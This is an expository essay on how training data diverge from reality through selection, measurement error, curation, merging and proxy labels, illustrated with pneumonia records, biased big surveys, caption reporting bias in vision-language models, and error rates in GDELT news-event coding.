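# Training data as a stand-in for the real world: recording, curation, merging and substitution

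## What training data stand for

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from. A developer gathers many examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them as closely as possible. For a system that reads chest X-rays, an example is an image together with the entry "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, an example is a stretch of text together with the word that came next. The answer that the model learns to predict in each example is called the *label*.

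The model gets only records of the illness, or of whatever the text describes. Somebody chose to make these digital records, and other people later coded and sorted them and decided which to keep. Records usually resemble the world well enough to be useful, or machine learning would not work. But they also differ from it, often in regular ways, and a model learns the regular differences along with everything else. A *mismatch* is a difference between the data and what was true in the world, or between two datasets that someone treats as equivalent.

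### From an illness to a training example

*Selection* is whether an event leaves a record at all. A case of pneumonia, for example, can enter a dataset of X-rays only if the patient sees a doctor and somebody takes an image. According to UNICEF's *A child dies of pneumonia every 43 seconds*, families took only 60% of children with symptoms of acute respiratory infection to a health care provider in 2024 (68% among the richest, 50% among the poorest). *Community-acquired pneumonia* (Eilat-Tsanani, Kasher and Levine-Kremer, 2022) covers 4,230 cases that family doctors in northern Israel had diagnosed as pneumonia. The doctors referred 2,503 of them for an X-ray, and 1,920, or 45% of the total, had one. The odds of an X-ray were 2.4 times as high when the radiology facility was in the doctor's own city.

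A record can also be wrong because of faults in *measurement and coding*. Finding out how often requires a group in which everyone had the better test. *Diagnosing pneumonia in patients with acute cough* (Van Vugt, Verheij and colleagues, 2013) reports on such a group. General practitioners examined 2,810 European patients with a cough and noted at once whether they thought pneumonia was present. All the patients then had a chest X-ray within a week. The X-rays showed pneumonia in 140 patients. The doctors had identified 41 of these (29%), and had also diagnosed pneumonia in 31 patients whose X-rays did not confirm it. A dataset built from the doctors' notes would therefore contain 72 cases and one built from the X-rays 140, with only 41 patients in both.

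When data are recorded also matters. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) compared the first diagnosis of 1,385 emergency patients at a university hospital in Hannover with their diagnosis at discharge. All were first recorded as having pneumonia. About half (663) still had that diagnosis when they left, and the rest were discharged with other diagnoses, such as other lung diseases, heart failure and other cardiac conditions, and kidney problems. The discharge diagnosis can also be wrong, and the researchers grant that using it as the reference may overstate the disagreement.

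The diagnosis then needs a code or a label. *The development of a novel natural language processing tool* reports that, for the same 1,350 chest X-rays of children, experts counted 185 cases of pneumonia and the diagnosis codes gave 205. Often a program derives the label from the radiologist's written report, which adds more errors. In *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, 71.4% of the radiology reports that a set of rules flagged as pneumonia described pneumonia as present.

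The next step is *curation*, in which whoever assembles the dataset decides which records to keep. Eilat-Tsanani and colleagues kept the first visit in each six-week period and left out emergency visits, visits after a hospital stay, and X-rays taken more than 14 days after the first visit. These rules are sensible for a study of family practice. But anyone who reused the file to train a model of pneumonia in general would have no data on emergency visits, and could not distinguish a patient whose only X-ray was on day 15 from one who had none.

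One clinic rarely has enough records, so developers combine several collections, and *merging* raises the question whether a label means the same as its neighbours. Van Vugt and colleagues counted only what the X-ray showed. In *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, a study of outpatients in which not everybody had an X-ray, either a clinical diagnosis or an abnormal image was enough. If one applies the wider rule to Van Vugt's patients, the number of cases goes from 140 to 171, because the 31 unconfirmed clinical diagnoses now count. Both rules are defensible. Put the two collections in one file, however, and two patients with the same symptoms and the same clear image can carry opposite labels. (Hospitals differ in their machines and their patients as well, which causes a separate kind of trouble.)

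The last way data can differ from the world is *substitution*, where the recorded quantity is not the one that was wanted. A health ministry may want to know what share of children with pneumonia get antibiotics. UNICEF explains that interviewers in household surveys cannot establish whether a child had pneumonia, so they ask whether the child had a cough with fast or difficult breathing in the past two weeks. Many children with these symptoms never had pneumonia and rightly got no antibiotics, but they are counted in the denominator. As a result, even if the interviewers make no mistakes, the survey understates the share of pneumonia cases treated with antibiotics.

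### Constructs, proxies and measurement error

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced to machine learning a vocabulary that social scientists use for this problem. A *construct* is a quantity one wants to know but may not be able to observe, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. To measure it, one picks something observable and assumes a relation between the two, which Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement model. In the simplest such model, a single observable quantity, called a *proxy*, stands for the construct, as income does for socioeconomic status or the cost of care does for the need for care. They add a separate "measurement error model" for the difference between the observable quantity and its recorded value.

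The two gaps call for different repairs. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the British benefits system Universal Credit measured income over a rolling one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Here the income figure was wrong. In another of their examples, an artist has great wealth and a low income. The income figure may be correct but still give a false idea of the artist's status, so recording income more carefully would not help.

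(The word "proxy" has another use in research on discrimination. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, apply it to a feature that correlates with a protected class, such as a postcode that reveals race, whether or not the developers had trouble observing anything.)

*Measurement error* is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Its size matters less than what it correlates with. If many people measure someone's height with an unbiased ruler, their errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. But Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. Averaging men's and women's heights from a million such profiles would give precise but inflated figures and exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

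Labels that people assign by hand are measurements in the same sense. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an annotator's label as the true value plus an error. They split the error into parts that come from the item (an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image), from the annotator's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and from the situation, such as fatigue. Asking more annotators therefore helps with fatigue and individual quirks, but not with items that lead nearly everybody to the same wrong answer.

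### What a model learns from records

This section uses some notation to show exactly where the problem arises. The first three symbols follow *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of proxy labels in systems that support human decisions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | the true value of what the developers want to know | whether the patient has pneumonia |
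| Y | the recorded value, which serves as the label | the entry in the file |
| X | the inputs that the model receives | the image, age, symptoms |
| D | the source of the record | the hospital or study |
| R | 1 if the case left a record that is still in the dataset, 0 if not | whether there is an X-ray on file |

Selection and curation act on R. Faulty measurement, faulty coding and substitution all separate Y from Y*, and merging mixes different values of D.

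Training makes the average error over the examples as small as possible. Take all the recorded cases that share the same inputs x, and let q be the fraction of them with the label 1. If the model gives these cases the probability p, its average squared error on them is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the error is smallest at p = q. The logarithmic loss that developers use for language models, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), has its minimum at the same point. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore leads towards

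P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1),

which is the frequency of the *label* among *recorded* cases with those inputs. The developers wanted P(Y* = 1 | X = x), the frequency of the condition among all such people. Neither Y* nor the cases with R = 0 appear anywhere in the calculation. The same holds for a language model in its basic training, where X is the preceding text and Y the next word: it learns how often a word follows in text that people wrote and somebody kept, which may be quite different from how often the thing happens.

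Van Vugt's patients give an idea of the size of the gap between Y and Y*, if one takes the X-ray as the truth. A model trained on the doctors' diagnoses would learn an overall rate of 2.6% (72 of 2,810) in place of 5.0%. That alone would be easy to repair. Write p(x) for the true probability of pneumonia, s for the share of real cases that doctors catch and a for the share of healthy patients whom they wrongly diagnose. Then

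P(Y = 1 | X = x) = s·p(x) + a·(1 − p(x)),

with s = 0.29 and a of about 0.01. If s and a were the same for every kind of patient, the model would still rank patients in the right order, and anyone who knew the two numbers could solve for p(x). They are probably not the same. Van Vugt and colleagues found less severe symptoms in the cases that the doctors had missed, so s depends on x, and a model trained on these diagnoses would learn to give mild pneumonia too low a probability relative to severe pneumonia. No single correction factor would undo that.

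The effect of R can be larger still. In *Predicting pneumonia in primary care*, Moore, Stuart and colleagues studied a British cohort of 28,867 adults with lower respiratory infections. Of these, 718 had an X-ray within a week, and 106 of those X-rayed had pneumonia. The pneumonia rate is 14.8% among patients with an image, but 0.37% across the cohort if a dataset treats everyone without an image as free of the disease, a 40-fold difference. Van Vugt's 5%, from a study that X-rayed everybody, lies between the two, but it can't be taken as the true British figure because the two studies' patients may have differed in other ways.

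Whether this kind of selection biases the model depends on its cause. Suppose that some patients have no X-ray only because the facility is far away. If distance is unrelated to pneumonia given the symptoms, then P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), and the developers have fewer examples but not misleading ones. But if a doctor orders the X-ray because the patient looks unwell in a way that nobody writes down, the decision depends on information that Guerdan and colleagues call a model unobservable. Among patients with identical entries in X, those with an image are then sicker than those without, and the model will overestimate the risk for patients without one.

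Merging has its own term in the formula. In a combined dataset the learned frequency is an average over sources:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1) = Σ_d P(D = d | X = x, R = 1) · P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = d, R = 1).

One source labels all the patients with a clinical diagnosis and a clear X-ray as 1, and the other labels them all as 0. If each source contributes the same number of these patients, and X does not reveal the source, the model learns a probability of one half. That value comes from the ratio in which somebody mixed the two sources, though it looks like doubt about the patient.

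### Mismatch, distribution shift and misalignment

Developers usually check a model by holding back part of the data and measuring how well the model predicts the labels there. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this tests only one of the two steps in building a model, the prediction of Y. It does not test the measurement step, the decision to let Y stand for Y*, because the held-back labels have the same faults as the rest. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the label without error and asks what worries remain. Those worries often concern the measurement step.

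A test on held-back data can also mislead when every record is correct. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, for instance because the patients are older or the disease is rarer. Such shifts are common. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers usually build automated decision systems for a different population, task or environment from the one in which an institution later uses them. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external evaluation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model did badly outside its original setting, but these figures do not show how much of the failure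 came from shift and how much from the labels.

Mismatch is a property of data and can be looked for before training. A trained model is *misaligned* if it predicts or pursues something other than what its developers intended. Mismatch can cause misalignment, as the formulas describe, because the model lowers its average error by reproducing any departure of Y from Y* that is predictable from X. More data of the same kind and a larger model will then bring it closer to Y but not to Y*. Misalignment can also have other causes, such as distribution shift or a badly chosen training objective, and a mismatch whose errors cancel may do no harm.

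The definition of misalignment includes the intention, so we can't tell whether a model is misaligned by looking at the model alone. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that rank patients for extra care by predicting what their care will cost. Patients with the same needs but poorer access to care have had lower costs, so such a model ranks them lower. The model is misaligned for a hospital that wants to find the patients in greatest need, but the same model, trained on the same records, would suit an insurer that wants to forecast its spending.

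## Which events leave a record

A dataset can give a false picture of the world even if every record in it is correct, because some kinds of event leave a record more often than others. Suppose 900 events of type A and 100 of type B take place, and 1% of the A events and 50% of the B events leave a record. The dataset then contains 9 records of A and 50 of B, so B accounts for about 85% of the records but only 10% of the events.

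The general rule takes one line. If r_A is the share of A events that leave a record and r_B the share of B events, then

P(A | R = 1) / P(B | R = 1) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [r_A / r_B].

The odds of the two types in the data equal their odds in the world times the ratio of their recording rates. In the example, the odds of A against B are 9 to 1 in the world and the ratio of the rates is 1 to 50, which gives odds of 9 to 50 in the data. The total number of events doesn't affect the proportions. Ten times as many events would leave 90 records of A and 500 of B, and B's share would still be 85%. A low recording rate doesn't by itself distort the proportions either. If one event in a thousand left a record, whatever its type, the proportions in the data would match those in the world, apart from chance.

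Anyone who knows the recording rates can undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate (9 / 0.01 = 900 and 50 / 0.5 = 100). But the rates are usually unknown, since the missing events left nothing to count. The correction also magnifies chance variation: 12 records of A instead of 9 would raise the estimate from 900 to 1,200. And it fails when a rate is zero, because no weighting of the recorded events can recover a kind of event that is never recorded. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) describes such a case in the FBI's list of homicides, which includes a killing by police only if the police department or the local FBI judged it justified.

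### How much a large sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far a very large dataset makes up for unevenness in how it was collected. The analysis covers the common case in which someone uses the average of the recorded cases to estimate the average of a whole population.

Let G be the quantity of interest, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 or 0, and let f be the fraction of the population that left a record. Since R is 1 for the recorded cases and 0 for the rest, the average over the recorded cases is mean(RG) / mean(R). Subtract the true average, mean(G), and the error is

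[mean(RG) − mean(R) · mean(G)] / mean(R) = Cov(R, G) / f.

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between leaving a record and having a high value of G, and σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. This is exact. It needs no assumption about why some cases left a record and others did not, though it does need the recorded values to be true. In the example of the 1,000 events, f is 0.059, σ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.62, and the product is 0.75, the difference between 85% and 10%.

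Correlations in real surveys are far smaller than 0.62, but it takes very little to ruin a big sample. A random sample of m cases from a large population has an average squared error of about σ²/m. If we set this equal to the square of the error above and solve for m, we get the number of random cases that would do equally well:

m = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ².

With half the population on record and a correlation of 0.05, m is 1 / 0.0025 = 400. Half of the Americans eligible to vote in 2016 is about 115 million people, and the average of their answers would be no more accurate than the average from 400 people drawn at random. On a question that splits the country evenly, both averages are typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Meng estimated from a large election survey that the correlation for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, the average from 1%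 of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is also about as accurate as the average from 400 people drawn at random.

Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√(N − 1) in a population of N. For the American electorate that is less than 0.0001, and Meng doubts that self-selection could ever match it. The usual margin of error doesn't account for ρ and shrinks as the sample grows, so a large biased sample produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

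The identity also applies to the frequencies a model learns, because each is an average over the recorded cases with the same inputs. If developers keep collecting from the same source, the number of records grows in proportion to the number of events, so f and the error stay the same.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because every case in it has R = 1. The calculation also needs the true figure from an outside source, and one was available for Covid-19 vaccinations in the United States in 2021. While several online surveys were asking American adults whether they had had a first dose, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was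 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by the polling firm Ipsos was 4.2 points off, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. In a population of 255 million adults, a correlation of about 0.011 is enough to cause a 17-point error in a sample of 250,000.

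Part of the reason is visible in who answered. People with no education beyond high school are 39% of American adults but were 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had weighted the answers by age and gender, and this group had a lower vaccination rate than graduates. Yet the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Whatever else separated those who answered from those who did not, the available characteristics failed to capture it. (Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship and rural residence.)

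Their method attributes the whole error to ρ, including any part from people misreporting their vaccination, so ρ measures the overall quality of the data and not selection alone. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports a similar problem in Germany, with a median error of 9.8 points across 34 surveys of vaccination among adults under 60. Of the 29 that differed significantly from the benchmark, 24 were too high.

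Training data usually grow when developers add a new source after using up the old one. Using intensive-care records from American hospitals, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding another hospital's records sometimes made a model less accurate at the hospital where it was to be used. The extra examples improved accuracy, but differences between the hospitals' data could reduce it by more.

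### What people leave unsaid

Text also records some things more often than others, since people seldom write down what everybody knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme questioned the assumption, behind much of the work on extracting knowledge from text, that how often people write about actions and properties reflects how often these occur in the world. They called the discrepancy *reporting bias*. A standard example is that "people murder" appears in text more often than "people breathe". The first of Gordon and Van Durme's five hypotheses, as Rudinger (2017) summarises it in lecture slides, is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to state it as their main point.

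The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation rests on tacit rules, or maxims: say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses these maxims to predict what people omit when they describe pictures. People will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", even when both are true, because the second leaves unclear whose left is meant and makes the position seem important. They will write "a group of cats" rather than "six cats" because giving the number takes more effort and few readers care about it. They will not mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball a boy is throwing comes down afterwards.

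These omissions matter for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and then answer questions about pictures or match them with captions. Kamath and colleagues looked for spatial language, counting, negation and temporal language in four collections of training text. LAION consists of images from the web with the descriptions that site owners attached to them. Paid annotators wrote the captions in COCO. The data behind the model LLaVA-1.5 include many texts that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, generated, and the data behind Molmo include long descriptions that annotators spoke aloud. For each type of language the researchers searched for a few keywords, such as "left of" and "under", and then read 100 of the hits in each collection to see how many really described the picture in that way. ("Jeans under $25" does not.)

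| Estimated share of texts (%) | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The estimates are rough and probably somewhat low. The search for negation, for instance, used the keywords "not" and "n't", so it would miss a caption such as "a street without cars".

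Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing tests. In the spatial test (412 images), a model has to identify whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. The counting test has 507 images with two to ten objects. In the negation test (800 images), the model has to pick the only true caption from four of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". In the temporal test (200 images), it has to determine whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenCLIP is a family of models, trained only on LAION, that score how well a caption fits an image.

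| Correct answers (%) | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
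| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not" and picked a caption that named something in the picture. It did best at counting, the type of language that is least rare in LAION, though the counting images also came from LAION. However, frequency and skill match only loosely. Negation is ten times as common as temporal language in Molmo's data, yet Molmo did better on the temporal test, even after allowing for the higher chance of guessing correctly. The tests differ in difficulty, and keyword counts miss other parts of the training that may have helped. For example, Molmo's training included the coordinates of objects in images.

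To find out whether more of the same data would help, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of training images (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Spatial and temporal scores did not improve with scale. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation, and the error on negation stayed at around 87%. Captions translated from other languages raised one model's negation score only from 11.5% to 15.5% and lowered the other three scores. These results fit the recording-rate rule, because two billion captions from people with the same habits include such details in the same proportions as 80 million. But some of the failure to improve may come from the training method. OpenCLIP is rewarded for picking the right caption out of a batch, which it can usually do from the objects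 alone, so it could ignore "left of" even where a caption contained it. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that such trends can break down at much larger scales.

Changing the instructions given to annotators had a large effect on what their captions mentioned. The researchers gave paid annotators the same 100 COCO images with one of four sets of instructions. Compared with COCO's original instructions, asking for negation, temporal language, counting and spatial language raised the number of captions with a negation from 2 to 52, with temporal language from 2 to 44, with counting from 23 to 39, and with spatial language from 8 to 14. Annotators supplied what the instructions named and little else. The instructions for PixMo, which is part of Molmo's data, cover counts and positions, and they produced 43 captions with counting but one with temporal language. Requiring at least 50 words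 roughly doubled the rate of spatial language and counting, but none of the 50 captions collected this way had a negation or a temporal relation.

The evidence that better captions lead to better models is weaker. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to collect a full training set, so they mixed an existing set of counting questions with LLaVA's data until 39% of the examples involved counting. Further training on 26,000 of these examples raised LLaVA's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of its ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The gain is small and covers only one of the four skills.

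The closed models in the table had nearly mastered the spatial test, and o1 came within three points of people on the temporal one. Negation remained hard for all of them. Their developers do not disclose the training data, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the better scores came from deliberately collected data, scale or something else. The models date from 2024 and have been replaced several times since, so their scores do not establish the limits of current systems. In 2024 alone, the best negation score among OpenAI's models rose from 22.2% to 64.7%.

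### Text models and rare names

Kamath and colleagues think text-only models have overcome their lack of common sense, thanks to large collections of obvious facts that researchers had people write out. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because negation and temporal language are also rare in LLaVA's data, much of which GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 may have learned from human writers to leave these out, as Kamath and colleagues think, or it may simply have followed its instructions, which requested counts and positions but not negation or temporal language.

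*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the frequency of records still matters. The study had several language models pick out names of places, people, dishes and drinks from short texts in Arabic and English. It compared the results with how often each name occurs in a large collection of web text, used because the developers had not published the real training data. Models often did poorly on names with fewer than ten occurrences and best on those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Above a million, accuracy in Arabic fell steeply, because many of the most common names are also ordinary words. One village, for example, has a name that also means "proposed". Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, found 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones in Arabic texts, but 99% and nearly 100% in the English translations. So more records of a string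 of letters help only while most of them refer to the thing in question. The study tested only name recognition, not whether a model overestimates how common rare events are.

### Which news reaches the dataset

Journalists select which events to report. They cover murders but usually not a death from heart disease at eighty, so the number of articles about a cause of death is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Collecting the articles adds a second selection, and two collectors who both aim to cover the world's news can end up with very different material.

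El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, compared two news collections for January to June 2023. CC-News is the news part of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that has supplied much of the training text for language models (82% of the raw tokens, or word pieces, for GPT-3). GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, monitors news in over 100 languages and automatically codes the events in it. In those six months, CC-News gathered about 104 million articles from 27,032 web domains, and GDELT gathered about 96 million from 63,325. Only 4,626 domains were in both collections, or 5.4% of all the domains, 17% of those in CC-News and 7% of those in GDELT. The hundred most frequent domains in each collection had only six in common.

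The true overlap is probably larger. In the list of the most frequent domains, some CC-News addresses begin with "www." (www.newsbreak.com, for instance), but none of the GDELT addresses do. El Ouadi and Beskow do not mention removing this prefix. If they kept it, "www.example.com" in one collection would not have matched "example.com" in the other. They also counted two sections of the French newspaper *Le Figaro*, both in the CC-News top ten, as separate sources.

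The 5.4% is a share of domains and can't be read as a share of articles. A site with a million articles counts as much as a site with one, and many sites are small. El Ouadi and Beskow state that domains with ten articles or fewer supplied 46% of GDELT. But 63,325 such domains could supply at most 633,250 articles, less than 1% of the total, so the 46% must also refer to domains. Still, a matching error is unlikely to explain all the differences between CC-News and GDELT. English accounts for 44% of the articles in CC-News and 36% in GDELT, and CC-News includes more than 92,000 pages from the shoe company Nike, most of them product announcements and press releases.

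Publishers also influence this selection. A website can ask crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for such archives, not to visit, or it can refuse their requests. El Ouadi and Beskow say that a growing number of news sites block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, but they give no count. The effect on the data depends on which sites block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers and corporate press offices publish the same number of pages, and that blocking removes 60% of the newspapers' pages and 10% of the press offices'. The newspapers' share of the archive then falls from 50% to 31%. Since sites can add or lift a block at any time, that share may also change between crawls even if the newspapers publish as much as before.

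## How events, entities and relations become rows and labels

To count protests in a collection of news articles, a person or a program first has to turn the sentences into a table with one row per event. Similar conversions turn text into lists of facts about people and places, and radiologists' reports into labels on images. Every conversion loses information, and researchers have checked several against the source material to see how much.

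### From an article to a row

Much automatic coding of news follows CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme that sorts what governments, groups and individuals do to each other into 20 main categories, from making a statement to using unconventional violence. *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The software takes one sentence at a time, splits it into subject, verb and object, and replaces each with a code. In the paper's example, John Kerry, then the American Secretary of State, complains about Russia's support for Syria's Bashar al-Assad. The software codes this as US GOVERNMENT / DISAPPROVE / RUSSIAN GOVERNMENT, which replaces Kerry with his government and omits both Assad and what the complaint was about.

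The software then assigns a place, a date and a score on the Goldstein scale, which rates types of action from −10 (conflict) to +10 (cooperation). In GDELT, one of the two news collections compared in the previous section, each row also has a count of the articles that mention the event. Britain's Office for National Statistics points out that one article can produce several rows, each for a different aspect of the story. Several articles can also share a row, because GDELT merges some rows that appear to describe the same event.

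An invented case shows how this can go wrong. On Tuesday 3 March, teachers in the Kenyan city of Kisumu march for overdue wages, and five outlets cover it. Suppose the software merges two rows only if their actors, action, place and date all match. If a sentence gives no city or day, the software uses the country and the date of publication.

| Outlet | Sentence | Code | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
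| Local paper, Tuesday | Teachers marched against the government in Kisumu today. | TEACHERS / PROTEST / GOVERNMENT | Kisumu | 3 March |
| News agency, Tuesday | Hundreds of teachers rallied against the government in Kisumu. | TEACHERS / PROTEST / GOVERNMENT | Kisumu | 3 March |
| National paper, Wednesday | The union demanded that the government pay the teachers. | UNION / DEMAND / GOVERNMENT | Kenya | 4 March |
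| The same article | Teachers last struck against the government in September. | TEACHERS / PROTEST / GOVERNMENT | Kenya | 4 March |
| Foreign broadcaster, Wednesday | Police arrested twelve teachers. | POLICE / COERCE / TEACHERS | Kenya | 4 March |
| Weekly magazine, Sunday | Teachers protested against the government this week. | TEACHERS / PROTEST / GOVERNMENT | Kenya | 8 March |

The first two rows merge, leaving five. CAMEO treats the demand and the arrests as separate actions, so their rows are legitimate, though a day late. But a count of protests in Kenya in March will give three instead of one. One of the extra two is last September's strike with a new date. Wang and colleagues identify this as a common fault of coding sentence by sentence, because without the rest of the article the software often can't tell a new event from a reminder of an old one.

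A looser rule, such as merging all protests by teachers in the same country within a week, would handle the example correctly but would also merge a second march in Nairobi on Thursday into the first. Human annotators need a rule too. Hürriyetoğlu, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Event Coreference Resolution for Contentious Politics Events*, treated two mentions in an article as separate events if they differed in place, participants, organisers or type of event, or were at least 24 hours apart. Under these rules a march that moves across town is one event, simultaneous rallies in two cities are two, and a rally during a strike is separate from the strike. An article that refers to "protests" and then describes two of them gets three event numbers, one for the plural mention and one for each protest. Almost half of the event mentions in their articles shared an article with mentions of other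 events, so such decisions come up often, and the number of events in a dataset depends partly on the codebook.

Repetition can also be useful, because an event that many outlets cover may matter more, and some forecasters therefore use the number of mentions. In *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022) built separate series from GDELT for the number of mentions and the number of rows, and let their model select between them. They also kept only events from an article's lead paragraph. Counting each row once removes the repeated mentions within it, but would still count the magazine's second row for the same march.

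### How often the rows are right

GDELT publishes the web address behind most of its rows, so outsiders can go back to the articles. Wang and colleagues took all 431,549 protest records from April 2013 to early July 2014, of which 344,481 had a working address. They filtered these by keyword and date and removed duplicates, which left 113,932 records that looked like distinct, current protests. A machine-learning classifier judged 49.5% of these to be about actual protests, roughly in line with a check of 1,000 records by hand. In the end, they report, only 21% of the valid addresses pointed to a true protest event. (Multiplying their own figures gives 16%. Several records can share an address, which may explain the difference.)

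Many of the discarded rows were duplicate records of a real protest, so the 21% does not mean that the other 79% were false. Still, the raw number of rows was several times the number of protests. ICEWS, a crisis-warning database that Lockheed Martin maintained, did better. About 80% of its keyword-filtered records were about protests, and fewer than 20% of its records were duplicates.

If the excess were the same every day, the counts would still rise and fall with the protests. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing daily series for Latin America with the Gold Standard Report, which people coded by hand from local and international news. The correlation was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, so each shared only about 5% of its day-to-day variation with the hand-coded series. GDELT and ICEWS correlated with each other at 0.317. Agreement improved with weekly or monthly totals and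 during large waves of protest, such as the one in Venezuela in early 2014. Some of the disagreement arises because ICEWS was meant to cover strategic interactions, often between states, while the Gold Standard Report was meant to cover local issues. Even so, the daily correlations give little reason to rely on either database to identify the day a protest took place.

Comparisons over time have a further problem. The number of rows is roughly

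rows = N × c + F,

where N is the number of events, c the average number of rows per event and F the number of false rows. GDELT has added many sources over the years, and Wang and colleagues complain that the project was not entirely open about how. New sources raise c, because more events get a row and each event gets more of them. If c doubles while N stays the same, a graph of the rows shows a doubling of protest. Researchers often divide by the total number of rows in the same month, but by the rule for recording rates in the previous section, this helps only if c rises equally for every country and type of event. ICEWS kept a more stable set of sources for nearly 25 years.

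More recent checks of GDELT still find many errors. In *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, Hong, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the participants and event type in 1,200 records from 2021 with the source text. The coding was right for about 56% of the records from English articles and 53% of the others, although the researchers counted incomplete fields as correct. They also used American events from 48 days to estimate that up to 20% of records were redundant. They counted records as duplicates only if they had the same participants, type and place and fell within 24 hours of each other. This test would have found no duplicates among the five rows from Kisumu, because rows for the same march differed in place and date. It could also count two different marches with the same codes as duplicates.

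A test from 2026 concerns GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph, a separate table that lists the people, organisations, places, dates and quantities in each article. GDELT has published the format but not the software. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, wrote a program from the public documentation, ran it on 193,550 English articles that GDELT had already processed, and compared the two outputs. The measure of agreement is

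F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in one list + items in the other),

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

| Field | F1 |
|---|---|
| Places | 0.65 |
| People | 0.65 |
| Dates | 0.42 |
| Organisations | 0.42 |
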